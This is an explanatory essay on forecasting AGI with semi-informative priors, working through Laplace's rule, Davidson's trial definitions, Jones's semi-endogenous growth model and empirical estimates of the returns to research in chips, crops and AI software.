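# Counting each doubling of cumulative research effort as one equal trial toward AGI

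## Background: forecasting AGI from a record of failed trials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It may be a single system or a collection of narrower ones that together cover these tasks. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth. Most forecasts of its arrival are based on how capable current systems are, how fast they are improving, and how much computation a human-level system might need. Another family of forecasts estimates how likely AGI is to appear soon from only the amount of effort put into AI each year and the fact that AGI has not yet appeared.

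Forecasts of this kind treat past research as a run of failed trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster uses the length of the run to estimate the probability that the next trial will succeed, and then the probability that at least one of the next ten or twenty will. A trial is a fixed step in some input. It could be a calendar year, a year of work by one researcher, or a doubling of all the research done so far, and these choices can lead to very different forecast dates for AGI.

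The fullest treatment is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in March 2021 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The definition of AGI above is his. He begins with a much older idea from probability theory.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the estimate for the next day is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Without these additions, the estimate would be 100% even after two days, which is far too confident.

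With AGI the record consists of failures, so after n of them the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If the count starts at the end of 1956 and each year is a trial, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020, and the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If that year failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1/67. To reach a figure for 2036, Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter companion piece, multiplies the chances of failure for the sixteen years from 2021:

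65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Every term in between cancels. The chance of sixteen more failures is about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

Laplace's rule gives implausible results when applied at the start of the record. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and people knew this in 1956. Davidson argues that this mistake also affects the later forecast, because under the rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the run of failures so far. He compares this to guessing that a building will stand for about another month because it was finished a month ago, when general knowledge about buildings would support a better estimate.

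A related fault is that Laplace's rule makes forecasts for the early years depend on the length chosen for a trial, which should not matter. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a month or a decade. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is therefore 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The figure for 2036 hardly changes (it is still 20% with one-month trials), because by 2020 the failures far outweigh the starting assumption.

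### The semi-informative prior

Davidson keeps the trials but replaces Laplace's starting belief, a flat line over the possible values of p, with a beta distribution. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(v−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Here v is the number of virtual successes and b the number of virtual failures, which correspond to Laplace's imaginary observations. Setting both to 1 gives his flat line. Davidson calls the result semi-informative because the forecaster chooses the curve based on how long comparable projects have taken.

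A forecast then needs four inputs. The first-trial probability (ftp) is the chance of success assigned to the first trial, and it equals v/(v + b). The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The start date determines which failures count, and the trial definition determines how many trials a given period contains.

After n failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

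1 / (1/ftp + n/v)

One term in the denominator represents the starting belief and the other represents the evidence. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds one virtual success the most reasonable of the three. If the chance per trial really were 1 in 100, a run of 100 failures would happen only about 37% of the time, so it ought to lower the estimate by more than a tenth. A drop to 1/1,100 would suit someone who already knew that AGI was either very easy or very hard. Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1.

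With one virtual success the arithmetic becomes very simple. The number of virtual failures is b = 1/ftp − 1, and the chance that the next trial fails, after n failures, is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). Multiplying such terms over k further trials produces the same cancellation as before and leaves (b + n)/(b + n + k). The chance of at least one success within the next k trials is therefore

k / (b + n + k)

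Setting n to 0 and k to b gives a probability of one half, so b is also the forecaster's initial median estimate of the number of trials needed.

Davidson gives the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller began with a 1/2 chance of rain on the first day, then b = 1, and the ten dry days lower the estimate to 1/12 for the eleventh day. The chance of rain at some point in the next five days is 5/(1 + 10 + 5), or 31%. If the traveller began at 1/50, then b = 49, and the same ten days lower the estimate only to 1/60. The five-day chance is then 5/64, or about 8%.

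The formula uses only the sum of virtual and real failures. Someone who started at a probability of 1/10 and then saw ten failures holds the same belief as someone who started at 1/20 and has seen none, and both will update identically on later trials. So an earlier start date, which adds failures, has the same effect as a more pessimistic starting belief.

For one-year trials counted from the end of 1956, the formula gives these results:

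| First-trial probability | Virtual failures (b) | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 91% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 17% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1% | 1.5% |

Cutting the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/50 reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than half, because the 64 real failures outnumber the virtual ones. At lower values, the 2036 probability falls almost in proportion to the first-trial probability. A forecaster who puts AGI by 2036 at around 1% is therefore relying on an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard, and the decades of failure lower that estimate very little.

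The starting belief therefore matters more than any other input. To choose it, Davidson compares AGI with four classes of event: goals that a serious scientific field is explicitly pursuing, technologies that transformed work and society, other ambitious technologies under development in 2020, and notable mathematical conjectures. The conjectures have the best data, with about a 1/170 chance of a solution in any given year, but he thinks they are the least relevant. He gives most weight to the goals of scientific fields, for which he lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from that list, he arrives at a cautious 1/300 per year. His preferred range for a one-year trial is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and he describes all the supporting arguments as fairly weak.

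### A constant chance and a falling estimate

The phrase "constant but unknown" refers to the true chance p, which stays the same in every trial even as the forecaster's estimate of it falls. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, distinguishes p from the probability that one assigns to the next trial, which expresses a belief about p.

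In one of Davidson's examples, a coin toss has determined whether a red button makes a popping sound on 80% of presses or on 1%, but nobody has seen the result. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average of the two, 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the estimate for the next press drops to about 14%, even though the button has not changed, because silence is much more likely from a 1% button than from an 80% one. With AGI, the possible values of p form a continuous range, and each failure shifts belief towards the low end in the same way.

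Later research builds on earlier work, so research is not much like a series of identical trials. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tests how much this matters with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. When he sets this model and the repeated-trial model to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years, their estimates for the next year agree within a factor of two after about fifty years of effort.

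That agreement holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain and so must allow that there might be only one. A forecaster who claims to know more can get a very different answer. For example, if three independent tasks remain and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of completion by 2036, the chance that all three are completed by then is 0.8%. The simple model is therefore a fair approximation only for someone who has no view on how far the field has come.

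### Three candidates for the trial

Nothing so far requires a trial to be a year. One alternative is the researcher-year, meaning one year of work by one researcher. Another is a fixed proportional increase in cumulative effort, the total of all researcher-years spent on AI up to a given date. (Davidson also applies the method to the computation used to train the largest AI systems, which is a separate question from research effort.)

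If a field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years and employs 100 people, its next year of work is one trial if trials are calendar years and 100 trials if they are researcher-years. If a trial is a 1% increase in cumulative effort, the year contains between nine and ten trials, because it raises the total by 10%. After ten years with the same 100 people, the total is 2,000 researcher-years. The next year is still one calendar trial or 100 researcher-year trials, but it raises the total by only 5%, which is about five trials of 1%. When trials are defined as proportional increases, a field has to keep growing to maintain its rate of trials.

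The definition of a trial can affect the forecast more than the other assumptions do. When Davidson kept Laplace's 50% starting chance but defined trials by researcher-years instead of calendar years, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 20% to 71%. Much of that gap comes from the implausible starting chance, and more sensible values narrow it.

Davidson favours the proportional rule, which he derives from an economic model of how research drives technology. He defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years and calls this the "researcher-year" definition, although a trial is not a single researcher-year. In his summary, he expresses the same rule in terms of doublings, with as many trials between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000.

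Assuming that every 1% increase in cumulative research effort has the same chance of producing AGI is equivalent to assuming that every doubling does. Increases of 1% compound, and 1.01^70 is almost exactly 2, so a doubling is about 70 such increases. If each increase has chance p of producing AGI, each doubling has chance 1 − (1 − p)^70.

The forecasts also match if the virtual failures are converted to the same unit as the trials. A doubling contains about 70 steps of 1%, so someone who assigns 1,400 virtual failures to 1% steps should assign 20 to doublings. The chance of AGI within the first doubling is then 70/(1,400 + 70) counting in steps and 1/(20 + 1) counting in doublings, both of which equal 4.8%. Davidson's calculations use steps of 0.01%, nearly 7,000 per doubling, so that step size doesn't affect the results. Converting the virtual failures also removes the fault in Laplace's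 rule that made months and years give different forecasts, because the first-trial probability is now lower for smaller trials.

Unlike the other two units, doublings of cumulative research effort can be counted only if some effort had already gone into the field when counting began, because a total of zero cannot double. In the notes to the original edition, Open Philanthropy therefore assumes a small number of researcher-years before 1956.

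### Evidence that the prior leaves out

Davidson imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, receiving only a yearly bulletin on the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers, and on whether AGI exists. He asks what this person should believe about AGI. The person also knows that a serious scientific field is trying to build AGI, that most relevant experts think it possible in principle, that such fields have a good record over the past few centuries, and that AGI would have an enormous effect on society.

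Davidson's method excludes all evidence about the content of AI research. This evidence includes what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how they compare with the brain, estimates of how much of the path to AGI is complete and how much computation AGI would need, and AI researchers' opinions about when it will arrive. The method excludes even the modest claim that AGI would not arrive within two years of 2021. Davidson intends the result as a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust using the excluded evidence. He concedes that some people consider that evidence the most important of all.

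In 2021, Tom Davidson thought the evidence his framework left out pointed in both directions. Expert surveys gave higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades than he did, but the gap between existing AI systems and AGI was evidence against AGI in the next few years. To account for that gap, he suggested assuming in advance that some of the coming years would pass without AGI. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowered his overall estimate for 2036, a weighted average across several trial definitions, from 8% to 4.6%.

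The estimated chance of AGI by a fixed date falls as years pass without it. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%, at the end of 2020. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed trials with ten years left, and the chance will be 10/379, or 2.6%, regardless of how much AI systems improved in those six years.

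## How research effort becomes technological progress in the growth model

To justify counting doublings of research effort, Davidson connects effort to the level of technology, and then the level of technology to the chance of AGI. He takes the first connection from economics. Many economists attribute the long rise in living standards to a growing stock of ideas, so their models need an equation for how quickly researchers produce new ideas. Davidson uses the equation that the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones gave in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995).

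### Jones's equation

In its general form, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the technology level. For Jones it is the stock of ideas available to a whole economy, and for Davidson it is how advanced AI is. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per year, not its percentage growth rate. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant that sets their general productivity.

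The idea-returns parameter φ describes how the existing level of technology affects new research. Jones (2004) describes two opposing effects in *Growth and Ideas*, a survey of these models. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which he calls standing on shoulders. But people may also find the most obvious ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find, just as fish get harder to catch as a pond's stock runs down. The first effect is stronger if φ is positive, the second is stronger if φ is negative, and they cancel out if φ = 0.

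The crowding parameter λ describes how a year's output depends on the number of people working at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Jones suspects the true value is lower, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only 41%. Davidson sets λ to 1.

L simply counts researchers, so the equation treats them as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Jones's fuller 2004 model weights researchers by their education, but a weighted count has the same flaw.

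To see what φ does, suppose that λ = 1 and that 100 researchers raise the technology level by 0.1 per year, or 10%, when it is at 1. The table gives the results once the level has reached 4.

| φ | Yearly rise in A from 100 researchers | Growth rate of A | Researchers needed for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 200 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 400 |
| −1 | 0.025 | 0.6% | 1,600 |

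At φ = 0.5, each researcher now adds twice as much to the technology level as before. Growth has still halved, because the level itself has quadrupled. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the general rule:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology advances. A constant number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

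### Why Jones put φ below 1

Economists had worked with similar models in the 1960s. Edmund Phelps in 1966 and William Nordhaus in 1969 both concluded that long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth, which Nordhaus called a "peculiar result". Interest then faded until Paul Romer revived it with a series of papers that ended in 1990. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and separately Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, soon followed with their own models.

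The models of the early 1990s in effect set φ to 1, so the denominator in the growth rule equals 1 at every technology level and growth depends only on the number of researchers. Abdih and Joutz (2006) explain that any policy that moved more people into research, such as a research subsidy, could then raise long-run growth. A less welcome implication is that growth keeps accelerating as long as the number of researchers rises.

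Jones compared this implication with the record. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold. With φ and λ both equal to 1, growth should also have risen about eightfold, from around 2% a year to around 16%. Even with λ at 0.5, it should have nearly tripled. US income per person actually grew by about 2.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by about 1.7% a year after 1970. A constant growth rate of 1.8% a year fits the whole period from 1870 well.

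Davidson relies on the same pattern. Across twentieth-century research, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. If φ is below 1, these facts are compatible. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ and A^(1−φ) must grow equally fast, which happens when

growth rate of A = λ/(1−φ) × growth rate of L

The economy tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster, the denominator in the growth rule outpaces the numerator and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the opposite happens.

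The multiplier λ/(1−φ) is called the returns to research, r. With λ = 1, it is 2 at φ = 0.5, 1 at φ = 0 and 0.5 at φ = −1. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology therefore grows in the long run by 8%, 4% or 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still advances, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research generates growth inside the model but, as Jones (1995) points out, the long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

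The evidence counts strongly against steady acceleration, but it doesn't determine the value of φ. In his 2004 survey, Jones accepts that the data do not necessarily rule out a value as high as 0.95, which would behave much like 1. He came to think that the stability of US growth was partly a coincidence. In a 2022 article summarised in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he argues that growth ran well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education improved, talent and other resources went to better uses, and a rising share of people worked in research, none of which can continue forever.

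Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews a rival explanation of the same facts, a group of models by Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others that keep φ at 1 within each line of products. In these models, the number of product lines grows with the population, so the number of researchers per line stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Jones objects that this works only if the number of lines grows in exact proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, growth accelerates again. If it grows faster, progress within each line dies away, and long-run growth depends on population growth, as in his own model. He concedes that only measurement can settle which kind of model is best.

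This dispute matters for Davidson's argument because, if AI research kept splitting into new subfields as these rival models describe, progress within a subfield would depend on how many people worked in it each year, and the field's cumulative effort would predict progress poorly. Jones's evidence makes a value of φ below 1 the natural starting assumption for AI, but it concerns whole economies rather than a single field, so the assumption still needs to be tested with evidence from AI research.

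### From yearly progress to cumulative effort

Jones's equation describes progress at one moment. To find out what a doubling of all past effort achieves, one has to add up progress over time. With λ = 1, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A^φ leaves only research effort on the right:

A^(−φ) × dA/dt = δ × L

The next step is to integrate both sides from the date when counting starts, at which the technology level is A0. On the right, adding up the number of researchers over the years gives S, the researcher-years worked since the start. On the left, the usual rule for integrating a power applies, provided that φ is not exactly 1. The result is

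(A^(1−φ) − A0^(1−φ)) / (1−φ) = δ × S

or, after rearranging,

A^(1−φ) = A0^(1−φ) + (1−φ) × δ × S

The technology level now depends on total research effort, not on when the work is done, so a thousand people working for one year take the field as far as ten people working for a century. This follows from setting λ to 1, and it is hard to believe, since some research has to wait for the results of earlier research. Davidson acknowledges that his definition of a trial leaves out the benefit of spreading work over time.

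The last step is to divide by A0^(1−φ) and raise both sides to the power 1/(1−φ):

A = A0 × (1 + S/R0)^(1/(1−φ)), where R0 = A0^(1−φ) / ((1−φ) × δ)

R0 is the starting effort. It is measured in researcher-years, and it equals the effort that would have raised technology from zero to A0 if the same equation had always applied. Adding it to the effort since the start gives cumulative effort, R = R0 + S, and the formula becomes

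A = A0 × (R/R0)^(1/(1−φ))

This is a power law, so each doubling of R multiplies A by the same factor, 2^(1/(1−φ)), whether R rises from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or from 1 million to 2 million.

| φ | A doubling of R multiplies A by | A 1% rise in R raises A by | To double A, multiply R by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.01% | 1.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 1% | 2 |
| −1 | 1.41 | 0.5% | 4 |

The rule holds for R but not for S. If a field starts with 1,000 researcher-years of effort, a technology level of 1 and φ = 0.5, another 1,000 researcher-years doubles R and raises the technology level to 4. The next 1,000 doubles S from 1,000 to 2,000, but raises R only from 2,000 to 3,000 and technology only from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25 instead of 4. The factor approaches 4 as the starting effort becomes a small part of the total. When S doubles from 100,000 to 200,000, technology rises by a factor of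 3.96. The choice of R0 therefore matters most in a field's early decades.

### Davidson's infinite past

Davidson reaches the same power law by a shorter route. He starts the integration in the infinite past, when the technology level was effectively zero. The term containing A0 then disappears, and the result is

A = k × R^(1/(1−φ))

where k is a positive constant and R is all the research ever done. Both versions describe the same curve, but they treat the starting effort differently. If counting starts at a given date, R0 is a separate quantity that the forecaster has to estimate. If it starts in the infinite past, R0 is simply the total of all earlier research, and finding it requires an assumption about how many researchers there were before the field existed.

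Davidson allows for a small amount of pre-1956 research, which he derives by assuming that AI technology was already growing at a steady rate by 1956 and that cumulative effort was growing as fast as the number of researchers. He regards such steady-state assumptions as standard in economics. They determine the starting effort. If the number of researchers has always grown at a rate n and is L0 at the start, the total of all past researcher-years is L0/n. A field with 100 researchers and steady growth of 10% a year would start with 1,000 researcher-years, half of them from the previous seven years.

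AI research had no such history before 1956, so the steady past is a convenient fiction. It can be checked against how fast technology was actually advancing at the start. Combining the definition of R0 with Jones's equation gives

R0 = L0 / ((1−φ) × initial growth rate of A)

In steady growth with λ = 1, the initial growth rate of A is n/(1−φ), so this again equals L0/n. Suppose instead that the same 100 researchers were raising the technology level by only 2% a year, with φ = 0. The starting effort would then be 5,000 researcher-years, and the next 1,000 would raise the total by a fifth instead of doubling it. A forecaster who assumed steady growth would count those 1,000 researcher-years as one doubling, but the correct count is about a quarter of a doubling.

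Tadepalli applies Jones's equation to AI research and integrates it from a starting technology level, as in the longer derivation, so he does not need an infinite past. He also allows λ to be below 1, in which case cumulative effort is the sum of L^λ over the years, and plain researcher-years are no longer an exact measure.

### What "harder at a steady rate" means

Economists often summarise this model by saying that ideas get harder to find, but they mean different things by it. Davidson uses the phrase for values of φ below 0, where each researcher adds less to the technology level than before. Tadepalli uses it for all values below 1, where each researcher adds less in proportion to the level already reached. The argument for counting doublings requires only Tadepalli's sense. At φ = 0.5, for example, each researcher adds more to the technology level than before, but each doubling of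 that level still takes more work than the last.

Difficulty rises at a steady rate because each doubling of technology requires multiplying cumulative effort by the same factor. The number of researcher-years per doubling grows by that factor each time. At φ = −1 the factor is 4. Starting from 1,000 researcher-years, technology doubles at totals of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, so the three doublings take 3,000, 12,000 and 48,000 further researcher-years. At φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.41, and the same three doublings take about 410, 590 and 830.

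The exact value of φ therefore does not matter for the choice of unit. Whether φ is 0.5, 0 or −1, equal proportional increases in cumulative effort produce equal proportional increases in technology. This is useful because φ depends partly on how one measures technology, which, as Tadepalli notes, has no natural units. If one researcher measures AI progress with some index and another uses the square of that index, they will describe the same history with different values of φ. A φ of 0 on the first index becomes 0.5 on the second, and −1 becomes 0. But a value below 1 on one index stays below 1 on the other, so both researchers will find a power law.

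The assumption that φ stays constant matters much more. The power law depends on it, and Jones chose a fixed exponent for simplicity, not because he had evidence for that exact form. If φ fell from 0.5 to −1 as a field matured, a doubling of effort would go from quadrupling the technology level to raising it by only about 41%, so doublings in 1960 and 2020 would be very unequal steps.

δ may not stay constant either. Jones's equation has no separate term for computing power, so if cheaper hardware makes each AI researcher more productive, δ rises over time. A late doubling of effort would then achieve more than an early one. Doublings count as equal steps in technology only if φ and δ both stay roughly constant over the whole history of the field, or if their changes offset each other.

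## Do ideas in AI get harder to find at a steady rate?

The case for counting doublings requires φ to be below 1 and to have stayed roughly constant since AI research began, but it doesn't depend on the exact value. Most empirical work estimates that value, usually through r, the returns to research, because r helps determine whether AI systems that did their own research would make faster and faster progress. These estimates are only indirect evidence about whether φ meets the two conditions.

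### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. It is constant if φ and λ are both 1, and it falls as the technology advances if φ is below 1.

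Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. For the whole US economy, they divide investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research. The calculation corrects for rising salaries, but it treats a graduate of 1949 as equivalent to a graduate of 2015.

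Computer chips are the most striking case. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, reports the figures but disputes what they mean. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a steady 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of effective researchers behind that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

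Dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of effort gives a rough value of r for each case. Setting λ to 1 then gives φ.

| Case | Technology growth per year | Effort growth per year | r | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 4.5% to 7.9% | 0.33 to 0.19 | −2 to −4.3 |
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.41% | 5.15% | 0.27 | −2.7 |

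Every value of φ is below 1, but the absolute progress made per researcher rose for chips and fell for crop yields. Each chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than a predecessor in 1971, and research productivity in chips fell only because the chips had become so much denser.

These cases also count against the rival models of Young, Peretto and others, in which research productivity within a single product line should hold steady. It clearly did not hold steady in chips. But the cases are not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues kept only those in which they could match a technology to the research behind it. They gave up on studying the price of light, for example, because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all affected it.

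### Patents, markets and weak statistics

One objection is that growth is a poor measure of ideas. If plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields will stagnate however productive the research is. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) therefore count patents, using 46 years of records on every US firm that files them. They find that researchers have become more productive at patenting, and that output has weakened for reasons unrelated to patents.

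According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, although the data are too noisy to rule out no change. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar. The essay blames markets. The stock market now places a lower value on the average patent, and less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

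This is good evidence against a strongly negative φ, but weaker evidence against a φ below 1. Suppose the technology level were the number of patents ever granted. If each researcher produced the same number of patents every year, φ would be 0. For φ to be 1, patents per researcher would have to rise in proportion to the total number of patents, which has more than doubled in the United States since 1977, and a 50% rise is well short of that. The tripling of breakthrough patents is harder to reconcile with a φ far below 1. But patent counts also change when patent law changes, as Erdil and colleagues point out, so they are also an imperfect measure of ideas.

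An older study of patents did find a φ of 1. In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), Michael Porter and Scott Stern compared US patents granted to establishments from different foreign countries and found that a country's research productivity rose in proportion to the stock of ideas it had already produced. Neves and Sequeira (2018), whom Erdil and colleagues cite, later pooled many independent estimates and found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. That would put φ below 1, but perhaps not far below.

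Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They fitted Jones's equation to the US productivity data of Bloom and colleagues and could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13). The data therefore give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity growth. If it had no effect, progress would depend on time, not effort, and doublings of effort would be an arbitrary way to count trials.

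λ and φ are hard to estimate separately because the number of researchers and productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. The data can be used to estimate the ratio of their growth rates, but by a rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues give, 67 years of data are only about as informative for separating λ from φ as three independent observations. Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ, with a standard error of about 0.8, and −4.4 for φ, with a standard error of about 2.5.

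They conclude that the data alone do not establish that ideas get harder to find, but that someone who already believes more researchers produce more progress can trust the finding. That belief seems safe enough for AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, observe that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. The objection about markets is also weaker in AI, where most studies measure how well software performs rather than its economic benefits.

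### Estimates for AI and other software

Studies of software usually measure efficiency, meaning how much less computation a program needs to reach the same result as before. Erdil and colleagues have their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. They convert gains in its Elo rating into savings in computation, with about 100 points equivalent to halving the computation required. They estimate that r is 0.83. The effect of research is statistically significant in the chess data (p = 0.004), unlike in the US productivity data.

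For four other fields they had so few data points that they used Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior belief about the parameters. The results therefore depend partly on that prior. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists the central values of r:

- 1.4 for computer vision, based on the computation needed to train an image-recognition system, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4
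- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, based on the amount of training data needed
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation of limited resources
- 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true

A doubling of research effort would therefore have made SAT solvers about 11 times as efficient but chess engines only 1.8 times. Uncertainty within each field is also large. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, draws on this work for its software value of about 1.25, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty.

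Forethought starts from these figures and adjusts them upwards. Most of the studies leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and including these might double r. They also count only progress in achieving existing capabilities with less compute, and including new capabilities might double r again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

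More recent work covers language models and the companies that build them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% range extends well below 1. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by staff growth at leading AI companies and gets 1.07. He focuses on the computation needed to run a model, because that determines how many automated researchers a company could operate.

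Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a very rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using a broader measure of effort that includes computing power as well as staff. They estimate that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so r is about 1.

| Field and study | Measure of progress | r | Range | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Erdil and colleagues) | Computation needed to play at a given strength | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.2 |
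| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | Computation needed for training | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | Computation needed for training | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.2 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Computation needed for training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| Leading AI companies (Tadepalli) | Mainly computation needed to run a model | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.1 |

The ranges for the chess engine and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals.

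The last column depends on setting λ to 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over their three subfields, are 1.40 for λ and about 0 for φ. A λ above 1 would mean that AI researchers who work at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Sequeira and Neves (2020) found the reverse when they pooled estimates from other fields. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ may be this high because it includes the effect of something else that was growing quickly at the same time, most likely computing power.

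### Why the estimates are fragile

Computing power for AI has grown very fast throughout the period these studies cover. Researchers use it to run experiments, so some of the progress the studies attribute to people may have come from more machines. The same problem exists outside AI. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) find that research equipment and researchers complement each other in producing US patents, so adding more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

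How much a doubling of cumulative researcher-years raises the technology level could depend heavily on whether computing power grows too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. They argue that if a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending approximates its share of influence on research. Suppose researchers have a third of the influence, computing power has the rest, and r is 1 for the two together. In steady growth, a doubling of cumulative researcher-years doubles the technology level if computing power grows as fast as staff. If computing power stays fixed, the same doubling raises the technology level by only 26%.

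Some advances also depend on scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of computation but fairly small gains to others. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Without ever larger computers, researchers might never have found the improvements that matter only at large scale, or had a reason to look for them. For reasons like these, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from a range of 1–4 to a range of 0.5–2 when computing power is fixed.

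Estimates of r also depend on how the analyst defines the field. The research input for a chess engine could be the people who work on the best engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that the narrow count often grows much faster when a field is new, because it starts from a lower base. If efficiency grows by 40% a year, r is 1 if the chosen group of researchers also grows by 40% a year, and 4 if it grows by 10%.

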